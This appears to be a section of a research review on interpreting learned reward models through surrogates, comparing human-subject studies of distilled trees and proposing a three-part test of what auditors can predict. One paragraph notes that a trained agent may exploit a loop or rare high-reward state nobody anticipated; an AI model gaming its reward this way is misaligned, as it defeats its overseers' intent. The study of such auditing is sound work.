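### Following a model and noticing its mistakes

The best-known experiments on readable models concern predictions, not rewards. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either how it worked or only its output. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information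 may have overloaded them.

This result counts somewhat against using surrogates, since auditors read them mainly to find mistakes. But the participants judged one price at a time, whereas an auditor looks for faults in the rule itself and can take as long as necessary.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested thirty people with training in reinforcement learning on a tree distilled from a neural policy for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants looked at game states alongside the tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

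The accuracy score compares people's answers with the tree's actions, not the policy's, so it mainly measures whether they can follow the branches. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers computed by a neural network, and its first branch tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Someone can answer that correctly without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack meaning and that they used only one game and one tree. Trust ratings don't show whether people understand the policy either, since Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can also raise trust.

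How much a person learns about a network by following a tree depends on how faithful the tree is. For another game, Qian and Zhao distilled a tree that chose the same action as the original policy in 54.7% of states, although it earned a higher score. Someone who read that tree perfectly would predict the policy's action correctly in little more than half of states. If a person predicts a tree correctly in 90% of states and the tree agrees with the network in 80%, the person can be right about the network in 70% to 90% of states.

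### Predicting the surrogate, the network and the agent

Someone who reads the linear surrogate for the delivery robot, fitted on data in which a person is nearby half the time, can predict the surrogate's output exactly in every state, but their predictions of the network's reward will be off by 0.25 on average. They will correctly predict that an agent trained on the network avoids people, but will miss that it drives at full speed everywhere else. Predicting the surrogate, predicting the network and predicting the agent are separate abilities, so a test of one doesn't measure the others.

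| Ability | Closest test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the surrogate | Qian and Zhao: people followed a distilled tree | The tree described a policy, not a reward |
| Predicting the reward network | Wehner and colleagues: a neural stand-in predicted a learned reward | No people took part |
| Foreseeing the trained agent | Anderson and colleagues: people predicted an agent's actions | They saw explanations of the agent, not a surrogate of its reward |

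Sanneman and Shah's demonstration test also bears on the last ability, because a person who can demonstrate the best behaviour knows what a perfect agent would do. But a real agent may find a loop or a rare high-reward state that the person never thought of, and none of these studies asked people to predict such behaviour from a surrogate.

Researchers could test all three abilities on the same participants. After reading a surrogate, the participants would estimate its reward for some states, estimate the network's reward for the same states, and pick which of several clips shows an agent trained on the network. A control group would see only a description of the task. Most people would guess that a delivery robot should slow down near pedestrians, so without the control group, researchers would credit the surrogate with what participants already knew.
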